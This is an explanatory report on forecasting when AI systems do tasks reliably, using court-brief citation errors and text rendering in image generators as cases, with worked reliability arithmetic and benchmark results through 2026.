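# Forecasting when AI systems will do a task reliably: text in images, court citations and benchmark trends

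## What does it mean for an AI system to do a task reliably?

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what systems will be able to do at all, but someone who wants to use a system for a particular job needs a forecast of when it will do that job dependably. Two small jobs make good test cases because a patient person can check whether the result is right. One is writing the requested words correctly in a generated image, such as the name, date and address on a poster. The other is citing real court cases and describing their contents accurately.

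An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that it generates more than 3 billion images a week. The product includes templates for flyers and posters, where a misspelled word is easy to notice. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions and draft documents. Lawyers and people who represent themselves use language models to write court filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They count a citation as hallucinated if it points to no real case, or if its name and reference belong to different cases. A real case is misrepresented if it is cited for a point that is not in the decision, and this error is harder to catch.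 Researchers compare systems on tasks like these using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

"AI can do this now" can mean three things. It can mean that a system has done the task at least once, which a single correct poster proves. It can mean that the system usually succeeds, which takes an average over many attempts to show. Or it can mean that the system succeeds so dependably that nobody needs to check the output before using it. Most benchmark scores are averages, so they can show that a system usually succeeds, but not whether its output still needs checking.

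Reliability is how consistently a system gets a task right over many attempts, as opposed to whether it can ever do so. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, work with a wider notion, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill. Besides consistency it includes robustness to rewording and technical faults, the ability to recognize a likely failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. Their complaint about average accuracy is that it cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A user can learn to work around the former. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, and found only small gains in reliability over a period in which accuracy rose a good deal. (Their measure of consistent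 outcomes gives full marks to a system that fails every time, so it means little without the accuracy beside it.)

### From single items to whole documents

A poster or brief contains many items, such as words or citations, and one wrong item can spoil the whole. The per-item error rate is the share of items that are wrong. The clean-document rate is the share of whole documents that contain no errors.

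Suppose an AI system gets each item right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one item doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. It then gets two items right with probability *p* × *p*, and a document of *n* items has no mistakes with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per word, a 20-word poster has no mistakes with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one poster in five has a mistake.

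By the same formula, a system needs *p* = *c*^(1/*n*) on each item to reach a clean-document rate of *c*. For 99% of 20-word posters to be clean, *p* must be about 99.95%, which allows one wrong word in 2,000. When errors are rare, the share of flawed documents is roughly the number of items times the per-item error rate.

Briefs require a much lower error rate than posters because they are longer. Liu and colleagues collected 323 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and extracted 27,949 citations, or about 87 per brief. The longest had more than 1,000. The table applies the formula to documents of three lengths.

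| Items right | 5-word sign clean | 20-word poster clean | 87-citation brief clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a benchmark that scores single citations, but it cuts the share of briefs with an error from 58% to 8%.

Real errors are seldom independent. They cluster because some requests, such as a poster with tiny print or a brief on an obscure point of law, are harder than others. For a given per-item error rate, clustering raises the share of clean documents, those with no errors, because the same number of errors falls in fewer documents. Suppose each document has 20 items and 1% of all items are wrong. If 5% of the documents are hard, with a fifth of their items wrong, and the rest are perfect, about 95% of documents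 are clean, against 82% if errors were independent. The share could be as high as 99%, if all the errors were in one document in a hundred with every item wrong, or as low as 80%, if no document had more than one error. The independence formula therefore gives a figure close to the lowest possible one, which makes it a cautious default when nobody has measured whole documents.

The higher average doesn't help a user whose requests are all hard. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of a system that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three-quarters of requests are for the harder task, the average is 35%, which is not the success rate on either task. When success rates differ between tasks, raising a benchmark's average to a power gives the wrong result. The correct method is to raise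 each task's success rate to that power and then average the results.

### Once in *k* tries, or every time

Repeated attempts at one task follow the same arithmetic as repeated items in one document. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, written pass@*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*, written pass^*k*. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced this second measure. The gap between the two widens quickly as *k* grows. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a system that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. In three tries, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

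Success at least once is the right measure when it is easy to pick out the good attempt. A programmer with automatic tests can generate ten versions of some code and keep whichever passes. But a customer-service system gets one attempt per customer, and every customer wants it to work.

A demonstration usually shows that a system has succeeded at least once. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presented a whiteboard covered in legible handwriting, captioned "Best of 8", a street scene full of parking signs, captioned "Best of ~8", and a labeled patent drawing, captioned "Best of ~16". These captions disclose that OpenAI selected each picture from several attempts, and other pictures on the page are marked as first attempts. The captions don't imply that the rejected pictures had spelling mistakes. But a generator that gets a picture right only one time in four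 has a 90% chance of producing at least one good picture in eight attempts, and only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of getting all eight right.

The terms of bets and forecasts can be lenient in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts a 2022 bet on whether image generators would follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. A description counted as solved if at least one of ten images matched it in every detail. A generator with a 7% chance of matching a description with each image would pass that test about half the time. The 2025 model got all five descriptions right on the first try, and the blog's author conceded that earlier models had got some of them right "by coincidence".

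Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) show in *One Success Isn't Reliability* how far the two measures diverge in current systems. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's simulated records ended up exactly right.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks done at least once in 20 | Tasks done all 20 times |
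|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, have almost the same average success rate. Kimi-K3 completed nearly every task at least once but few of them every time. GPT-6 Astra mostly either succeeded at a task consistently or failed it consistently. Its successes were heavily clustered, and it completed 231 of 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had had the same 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would have done so for only about one task in 50,000.

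The results also qualify Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has barely changed. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than the older GPT-5.4 but completed far more tasks on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70 tasks on all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 completed 241. The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from the previous generation. The benchmarks differ, so these results don't directly refute the finding, but they suggest that consistency can jump from one generation to the next, even when the average falls.

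### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

If a system completes *n* independent attempts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A system that fails with probability *f* on each attempt has a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of completing all *n* without a failure. The largest plausible *f* is the one for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05 for small *f* gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a drug trial did not detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

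If a system makes no errors in 300 attempts, a tester can claim that it is at least 99% reliable, but nothing stronger. A claim of 99.9% takes 3,000 error-free attempts, and the 99.95% per word that the 20-word poster needed takes 6,000. One error in 300 attempts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need around 475 attempts in total, with no second error, to get back to 99%. Liu and colleagues checked a little over 8,000 citations from eight models against legal databases, or roughly 1,000 per model. If one of those models had made no mistakes, the result would have supported a claim that its per-citation error rate was below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, almost a quarter of briefs with 87 citations would contain an error.

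The rule has two conditions that tests of AI systems often fail to meet. The first is that the attempts are independent. If errors cluster by brief, 300 citations from four briefs are closer to four trials than to 300, and repeating one question doesn't show how the system will do on other questions. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error was 7.3 points. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would hardly have reduced the correct standard error.

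The other condition is that the tester notices every failure and records no false ones. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. A benchmark with that many errors can distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one, but not 99% from 99.9%.

### The cost of an error and the cost of checking

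According to Rabanser and colleagues, how reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant, they argue, and still be unacceptable working alone. Simple arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *q* be the share of documents with an error, *C* the cost of releasing a document with an error, and *K* the cost of checking one document thoroughly. If checking catches every error, skipping it costs less on average only when *q* × *C* is smaller than *K*, that is, when *q* is below *K*/*C*.

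A party invitation is easy to check and easy to replace. The host reads 20 words in ten seconds and, if one is misspelled, asks for another picture. A generator that produces a clean invitation only half the time needs two tries on average, which is a minor nuisance. Image generators therefore became practical for invitations long before anyone could have trusted them unchecked. It hardly matters when they become reliable enough for that, because the host will look at the picture anyway.

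In a court brief, both checking and errors are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that looking up a citation and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes, and that a fabricated case costs the lawyer $50,000 in sanctions, fees and lost clients. Checking 87 citations then takes more than seven hours, or about $1,450 at $200 an hour. Skipping the check saves money on average if fewer than 2.9% of briefs contain an error. If errors are independent, that means fewer than one bad citation in 3,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 9,000 citations in a row without a mistake.

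A lawyer could save much of that labor by checking only the doubtful citations, if the system could identify them. The evidence that systems can do this is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at telling their successes from their failures on one benchmark but not on the other. Failures are not always visible either. In 67% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues analyzed, the system had changed some record and finished normally, with no error message at the end.

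The arithmetic also leaves out people other than the lawyer. When the filer does not check, the work passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, and courts have called the result an "enormous waste of judicial resources". People without a lawyer face a higher *K*, since commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 a query, according to Liu and colleagues, and the free ones have gaps. A filer who considers only their own interests will therefore stop checking sooner than the court would want. Still, perfection would be an odd standard, because human lawyers also make citation mistakes unaided. Liu and colleagues found more than ten while testing an automatic checker on briefs written before 2022.

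## Why did image generators misspell words, and what changed?

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) quotes the release notes of Stable Diffusion, a leading image generator, which listed "cannot render legible text" as a known limitation. Four years later, ChatGPT offers templates for posters. Whether a trend line could have predicted this change depends on what caused the errors and what removed them.

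### From prompt to pixels

Most of these programs are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, a computer adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained network can start from pure noise and remove a little at each of perhaps 50 steps until a picture remains.

Before the first step, a text encoder (a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it) converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which guide the network throughout. The network usually works on a compressed code of the picture, so after the last step a decoder turns that code into pixels. The network learns about writing mostly from the captioned pictures in its training data.

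A word therefore comes out right only if four conditions are met, and generators in 2022 had trouble with all of them. The encoder has to pass on the spelling, and the network must have learned from its training data to draw the words requested in a prompt. The network also has to put the letters in order, and the compressed code needs enough capacity to represent their strokes.

### An encoder that reads word pieces

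Text encoders split a prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and look up each token by its number in a fixed vocabulary. T5, the encoder in Google's image generator Imagen, represents 87% of the most common English words as single tokens. The number for "stomach" carries no information about the word's letters, so an encoder can learn the spelling only indirectly, perhaps from pronunciation guides and typing errors on the web. Liu and colleagues call such encoders character-blind and compared them with character-aware encoders, chiefly ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads text byte by byte.

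The first test, WikiSpell, measures spelling without any pictures. The model receives a word from Wiktionary and must output its letters separated by spaces. Scoring is by exact match, so an answer is correct only if every character is.

| Model | Reads | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest half of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | word pieces | 250 million | 14% | 29% |
| T5 XXL | word pieces | 11 billion | 66% | 65% |
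| PaLM | word pieces | 8 billion | 84% | 69% |
| PaLM | word pieces | 62 billion | 99% | 97% |
| PaLM | word pieces | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |
| ByT5 Base | bytes | 300 million | 97% | 97% |

T5 XXL, the text encoder in Imagen, misspelled a third of the most common words. Training all of T5 XXL on spelling raised its score on rare words from 65% to 90%, but on common words only from 66% to 68%. Rare words are made of tokens that they share with one another, so learning to spell one helps the model spell others. This doesn't help with common words that have their own tokens.

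For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained five image generators on the same 400 million captioned web pictures for the same number of steps, but varied the text encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one combined T5 XXL with a small ByT5. Each generator drew four pictures for each of 500 prompts, and each prompt asked for a sign with a specific word on it. An optical character recognition (OCR) program then read the signs.

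The paper reports that accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The character-aware generators scored at least 25 points higher on the most common words and 30 points higher on the rarest than the T5 generators, which had identical training. The true gap may be wider, because when people checked the pictures that the OCR program had marked as misspelled, they found the word correct in 34% of those from the largest ByT5 generator and 9% of those from the largest T5 one.

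The two kinds of generator also failed differently. The T5 generators got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures, and the ByT5 generators never did. Asking for another picture can fix an occasional misspelling, but not one that occurs because the encoder lacks the word's spelling. T5 generators also put regular endings on irregular verbs, such as "fighted" for "fought", in 11% of samples.

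ByT5 had also learned from more than 100 languages, which complicates the comparison, though that should have hurt its English, if anything. Byte-level encoders did worse on general prompts, where human raters judged that images made with T5 XXL matched the request better 60% of the time. The combined encoder closed this gap while adding only 4.8% to the encoder's size.

At least two developers have since replaced the encoder with a much more capable language model, though it still reads tokens. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose encoder is a model trained on both text and pictures, and it accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. CLIP, an encoder common in earlier generators, accepts at most 77. In *STRICT* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the 77-token limit explains why most diffusion models did markedly worse on texts longer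 than about 200 characters.

Liu and colleagues had concluded that character-blind models learn to spell dependably only above 100 billion parameters, which would have made this route impractical. That estimate was too high for image generators. *HiDream-O1-Image* (HiDream.ai, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter generator that also takes tokens as input and gets about 91% of words right on a common test.

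### A compressed code with little room for small letters

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a grid of patches and then restores it. Each patch usually covers 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 color values, which the autoencoder stores as perhaps 16 numbers. A letter ten pixels high covers little more than one patch, so the difference between an "e" and a "c" has to be stored in those few numbers. *TokBench* (2025), a test of how well autoencoders preserve text and faces, concludes that the lost information limits the quality of anything the generator draws.

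The Qwen team measured this limit in its *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The team compressed and restored about 3,000 pictures of dense document text, with English letters about ten pixels high, and compared what an OCR program read before and after. The last column below gives the average character-by-character agreement between the two readings.

| Autoencoder | Patch (pixels) | Color values per number kept | Text preserved |
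|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 8 × 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Wan2.1 | 8 × 8 | 12 | 80% |
| Cosmos | 16 × 16 | 48 | 15% |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0, wider code | 16 × 16 | 6 | 96% |
| DC-AE | 32 × 32 | 96 | 7% |
| RAE-DINOv2 | 16 × 16 | 1 | 4% |

Harder compression generally destroyed more text, but even a large code can lose it. The code in the last row comes from a network trained to capture what a picture shows, and it has as many numbers as the picture has color values, yet the lettering is still lost. Developers could easily miss such damage because the standard quality measures compare pixels, and restoring "orange" as "orango" barely changes those scores.

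Compression matters much less for large letters. *Neural Computers* (2026) reports that Wan2.1, from the second row, kept computer-terminal text sharp at 13 pixels but blurred it at 6. Compression therefore explains illegible small print on a poster better than a misspelled headline. Imagen supports this, since it misspelled words even though it worked on pixels without an autoencoder.

Developers have tried two remedies, keeping more numbers for each image patch and training the autoencoder on text. The Qwen team did both, using synthetic text with characters between 5 and 20 pixels in size. It had to put the text over ordinary pictures because autoencoders trained on plain backgrounds did poorly on real images.

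HiDream.ai instead removed the autoencoder, so its network predicts patches of pixels directly. It credits the model's accuracy on long texts to this change and to removing the separate text encoder. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of either change, because the model was also trained on text-rich data and with a reward for legible text. FLUX.2, which has an autoencoder, scores within two points of HiDream.ai's model on an English long-text test.

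### Captions that leave out the words

A network can learn to draw requested words only if its training captions report the words in the pictures. If a photograph of a bakery's sign is captioned "our new shop", the network learns that shops have letter-like marks above the door, but not how to draw particular words on request. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, which describes OpenAI's 2023 generator DALL-E 3, lists displayed text among the details that captions commonly omit. Many captions did include some of it, though. Liu and colleagues found text in about 71% of a random sample of 100 pictures from their own training set, and many of the captions matched that text at least partly.

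To remedy this, OpenAI used a model to write new captions. The researchers built a captioning model, then trained it further on long descriptions that covered the background, the style and any text in the picture. They ran it on every picture in the training set. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% originals, which they included to keep it from depending on the captioning model's stylistic habits. A generator trained this way works best with long prompts, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand short ones first.

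To test the idea, Betker and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators on original, short synthetic and long synthetic captions. Synthetic captions led to images that matched their descriptions better on a general measure of text-image similarity, but the researchers did not measure spelling. They report that DALL-E 3 could write text when asked but did so unreliably, with missing or extra characters. They suspected that the encoder, again T5, was the cause, and named character-level encoders as future work. DALL-E 3 also had a new decoder that made text visibly sharper, along with other improvements that OpenAI did not test separately. The paper provides good evidence that poor captions were a problem, but it can't show how much of the improvement in spelling came from better captions.

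Later developers wrote captions specifically to cover the text in images. For slides, comics and posters, the Qwen team uses captions that transcribe the words and describe the layout. HiDream.ai gives its captioning model the output of an OCR program and has it preserve the key wording and the reading order. Captions for synthetic pictures can reproduce the words exactly, because the program that draws each picture is given the text.

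### Letters drawn without regard to their neighbors

Even with a good encoder and good captions, the network must still put the letters together. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, tested whether diffusion models learn rules that connect separate symbols. In one experiment, every training picture showed 16 parentheses, with an even number of each kind. The network soon drew clear parentheses, but only about half of its pictures followed the rule, the share expected by chance.

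In another experiment, each training picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. The better of two networks got the sums right about 90% of the time, but almost always by reproducing combinations from its training data. Fewer than 0.5% of its pictures showed a new correct combination.

Lu and colleagues found that a network removing noise from one symbol relied mostly on the area around that symbol. They attribute this bias to training rather than architecture, because it appeared even in designs that can use the whole picture. They measured a similar bias in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 when those models drew text.

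The small experiments had no prompts, however. A generator asked for "bakery" receives the word from its encoder, so each letter can follow the prompt independently. The bias therefore explains meaningless lettering in the background of a scene better than it explains misspellings of requested words. In requested words, we would expect milder faults, such as a repeated or missing letter because two neighboring areas were not coordinated. Liu and colleagues still found these errors in their best generators and concluded that fixing them would require changes to the image network.

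One such change was to have a single model handle both language and images. Zhang and colleagues asked ten systems to draw document pages containing passages from Wikipedia. On English passages of 300 characters, OpenAI's GPT-4o got roughly 3% of characters wrong and Google's Gemini 2.0 got 9% wrong. Both are general-purpose models that also produce images. The next best system got about 34% wrong. FLUX 1.1 pro, given a long passage about Asia, drew a map of Asia. OpenAI and Google have published little about how they built these models, so joint training, better data and size are all possible explanations for their lower error rates.

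*Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using a small joint model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote text more accurately when it first produced a rough visual plan, which helped it arrange the text.

### Rewards for correct text

Ordinary training scores an image generator on its estimates of noise across the whole picture, so one wrong letter barely changes the score. A newer stage of training, reinforcement learning, scores the text in finished pictures. The generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt, often 24, and an OCR program compares the text in each with the request. Training then shifts the generator toward the pictures that scored above the group's average.

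In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), training with text accuracy as the only reward raised the scores of two fast generators from 35% to 85% and from 49% to 89%. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) applied a similar reward to a generator that builds pictures as a sequence instead of by diffusion. The paper's sample pictures show the training correcting misordered, missing and extra letters.

However, *TextPecker* (2026) points out that OCR programs often read a malformed letter as the intended one, so a deformed word can get a full score. In *TextVerifier* (2026), a study of Chinese text, rewarding only recognizable characters barely improved their accuracy, and most of the gain came from also checking their shape. The results in *Flow-Map GRPO* may be somewhat inflated because OCR supplied both the reward and the score.

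### Did the gains come from scale or from new methods?

The WikiSpell table is the best evidence for gradual improvement with scale. Among models that take word pieces as input, spelling improved from T5 Base to the largest PaLM with no change in how they processed text. PaLM's average score over seven languages rose from 52% to 79% to 92% as the model grew. A forecaster could have extrapolated that trend in 2022. *VTBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in one family of image compressors, whose larger versions garbled less text.

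The evidence that changes in method improved spelling is stronger, because several experiments changed the method while holding size or data roughly fixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a byte-level encoder produced better spelling than T5 XXL despite being 43% smaller. A version of Imagen with 6.6 times as much training still trailed the character-aware generators by at least 15 points on the most common words. Training another generator with rewards more than doubled its text accuracy without making its underlying model larger.

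Increasing model size alone has also done little to improve spelling recently. HiDream.ai enlarged its model more than 25-fold, from 8 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and the share of correct words rose from 91.3% to 92.2%. That removed about a tenth of the errors, although some of the remaining ones may be misreadings by the OCR program. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), modern gains are likewise driven increasingly by data, relabeled captions and later training stages "rather than by parameter scaling alone".

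A new method can still build on abilities a model already had. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 32 pictures per prompt before and after reward training. For skills such as counting and color, the original model already succeeded at least once on almost every prompt, and one picture from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. But the share of pictures that correctly placed one object beside another rose from 16% to 94%, a rate the original model did not match even with 128 attempts per prompt.

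Text rendering was a mixture of the two, so anyone who checked whether at least one of many attempts succeeded could have foreseen only part of the gain from rewards.

The overall improvement could look sudden even if each repair was modest. Suppose each of the four steps described at the start handles a word correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and developers raise the accuracy of each step to 99%, one step at a time.

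| Steps repaired | Words right | Five-word signs with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 3% |
| 2 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% |

The last repair is no larger than the first, but it takes the generator from failing on most signs to succeeding on most. A trend line through the first three rows of the last column would have badly missed this jump, and knowing the causes of misspelling would have helped a forecaster more. By December 2022, Liu and colleagues had shown that a small addition to the encoder removed much of the misspelling, and that the remaining errors lay mostly in the image network. Their results didn't show when the problem would be solved, but they were good evidence that engineers could solve it.

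## How accurately do image generators render text now?

Image generators can now render short English text almost without error. On a plain page of about 80 words, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 gets roughly 499 of every 500 words right. The share of pictures with no mistakes is harder to establish, because most tests report averages over words or characters and rely on another AI model to read the pictures. The tests also lag behind new releases. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 two months later (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), so results for GPT Image 2 describe a model two versions old.

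### How a test of text in images works

A tester writes a prompt containing the exact words to draw, called the target, and the generator draws a picture. OCR software or a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text, then transcribes any text it finds in the picture. A scoring program compares this transcript with the target.

Suppose the target is "GRAND OPENING SATURDAY" and the picture shows "GRAND OPENNING SATURDAY". The usual measures describe this one mistake very differently.

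| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy | Share of target words that appear exactly | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Edit distance | Fewest characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other | 1 |
| Character error rate | Edit distance divided by the length of the target | 1 of 22 (4.5%) |
| Exact match | Whether the whole text is right | No |

Researchers often rescale edit distance to run from 0 to 1, but not always in the same direction. A perfect copy scores 0 in Zhang and colleagues' STRICT but 1 in published tables for another benchmark, CVTG-2K. The character error rate can exceed 100% because an image may contain far more text than the target.

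If a reading program misreads correct text in a picture, the score drops just as it would for a real spelling mistake. One misread character barely changes the character error rate, but it makes a whole word count as wrong in word accuracy and the whole picture count as wrong in exact match. A program that gets one character in 1,000 wrong would fail about 11% of perfect pictures with 120 characters. Vision-language models can also miss real mistakes. They have learned which words are likely, so they may read "OPENNING" as "OPENING" and pass a picture that should fail. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a study of pictures dense with text, warns of such silent corrections, citing earlier research. Exact match is the measure closest to what someone printing a poster wants, but it is also the most vulnerable to both kinds of misreading.

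### Two benchmarks near their ceilings

The CVTG-2K benchmark tests how accurately image generators render several pieces of text in one picture. Its prompts describe advertisements, posters, memes and street views with two to five text regions each, according to *LLaDA-Image* (2026). OCR software reads the pictures, and the main score is word accuracy. The figures below come from *HiDream-O1-Image*.

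| Model (year) | 2 regions | 5 regions | Average | Edit-distance score (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev (2024) | 61% | 43% | 50% | 0.69 |
| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 88% | 82% | 86% | 0.95 |
| Nano Banana 2 (2026) | 75% | 80% | 79% | 0.89 |
| GPT Image 2 (2026) | 89% | 90% | 90% | 0.95 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro (2026) | 91% | 92% | 92% | 0.96 |

FLUX.1 dev made many more mistakes when it had to place five pieces of text instead of two. The number of pieces no longer affects the accuracy of the 2026 models, at least up to five. In November 2026, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reported an even higher average accuracy of 94.8% for the model SenseNova-U1.5.

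Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 79% on CVTG-2K, which suggests that it gets about a fifth of words wrong. Yet it came second among 24 model configurations in *UltraText Bench*, where the prompts contain much more text. OCR errors or the rules for matching words probably lower its CVTG-2K score, which is a reason to distrust small differences on that benchmark.

LongText-Bench uses longer passages, with 160 prompts in English and 160 in Chinese. A vision-language model reads each picture, and the score is the share of the target English words or Chinese characters that it finds. The scoring ignores punctuation, word order and extra text, so a poster that swapped the starting times of two concerts would get full marks.

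Ten strong models all score between 96.05% and 98.85% on LongText-Bench, according to published results collected in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Chinese image generator. The report calls the benchmark close to saturation, the point at which the leading systems score too near the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. The texts that models must render average only 120 characters, a length that current models handle easily.

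Even the order of the models near the top means little. GPT Image 2 ties for last among the ten, at 96.05%, but it gets a larger share of the words right on pages several times as long. The same reading program missed only about one word in 500 on GPT Image 2's short English pages, so it reads plain print well, but it may do worse on the decorated scenes in LongText-Bench. Some of the missing 4% is probably the program's misreading, and some may reflect different settings, since the scores come from several teams' reports.

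### What a score of 98% implies for whole pictures

An image generator can score well on character accuracy and still make mistakes in most pictures that contain a lot of text. If it gets 98% of characters right and its errors are independent, a picture with 120 characters has about a 9% chance (0.98^120) of having no mistakes.

LongText-Bench's English score counts words, so that calculation does not fit it. The English targets average about 184 characters, or roughly 32 words, so 98% accuracy per word would leave about 52% of pictures without an error (0.98^32). The Chinese score counts characters, but the targets average only about 57 characters, so the same accuracy per character would leave about 32% of pictures without an error.

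Both figures could be too low, because errors cluster and some apparent errors are misreadings, or too high, because the scoring doesn't count missing punctuation, stray words or text in the wrong place. Without a count of the perfect pictures, a LongText-Bench score of 98% doesn't show whether most pictures are perfect or flawed.

### From a paragraph to a full page

The MOSS-Image team built LongLongTextBench to separate the strongest models again. It uses 240 literary passages, half in English and half in Chinese. The shortest target text has 444 characters, close to the longest in LongText-Bench, and the average is about 1,340. Each prompt asks for a paper with a title, an author and a passage with its line breaks already in place. Each model generates four images per passage, and all four count toward its score. The reading program and scoring rule are the same as in LongText-Bench.

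The table shows the share of words or characters found for the shortest and longest passages. The last column also includes the medium-length ones.

| Model (year) | English, about 470 characters | English, about 2,850 | Chinese, about 460 | Chinese, about 1,770 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (2026) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 91.4% | 96.6% |
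| MOSS-Image (2026) | 98.0% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro (2026) | 89.8% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (2025) | 88.8% | 48.1% | 89.9% | 31.3% | 64.9% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (2026) | 92.8% | 41.7% | 69.8% | 13.3% | 55.3% |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | 34.1% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% | 11.8% |

Qwen-Image-2512 and GPT Image 2 have the same overall score on LongText-Bench, but they are 34 points apart on the MOSS-Image team's test. The team also trained one of the models it tested, and the test's design may have favored that model, though two others still scored higher.

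A low score can reflect refused requests as well as bad spelling. Ideogram 4.0 rendered 97.5% of the words on the longest English pages but only 44.9% on the shortest. Its safety filter refused 61 of the 160 short requests, and without those refusals it would have scored 72.4%. The distinction helps in diagnosing the model, but a user whose request is refused still gets no image.

STRICT (Zhang et al., 2025) shows how recent this ability is. GPT-4o, then the best model, got about 10% of the text wrong at 800 characters, 41% at 3,000 and 65% at 5,000, measured by rescaled edit distance. It did about as well in French as in English up to 400 characters, and somewhat worse in French beyond that. In Chinese, Google's Gemini 2.0 got about 70% wrong even at 50 characters. STRICT's scoring is harsher than the count of missing words used for GPT Image 2, because edit distance also penalizes words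 in the wrong order. But the gap between GPT-4o's 41% error at 3,000 characters and GPT Image 2's 2.7% of words missing at 2,850 is too large for the scoring alone to explain.

### Menus, receipts and slides

Menus and receipts, unlike a page of prose, have many small blocks of text, each of which has to be in the right place. *UltraText Bench* tests this with 432 prompts in 24 categories, from shop signs to invoices, half in English and half in Chinese. Each prompt specifies between 4 and 12 pieces of text. The English prompts average 490 characters at the easiest of three levels and 2,387 at the hardest, while the Chinese prompts average 395 and 744.

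A vision-language model receives each picture and the correct text, then gives six ratings from 0 to 100. The accuracy and completeness of the text make up 60% of the overall score, and its legibility another 30%. By this measure, OpenAI's generator improved rapidly over three versions.

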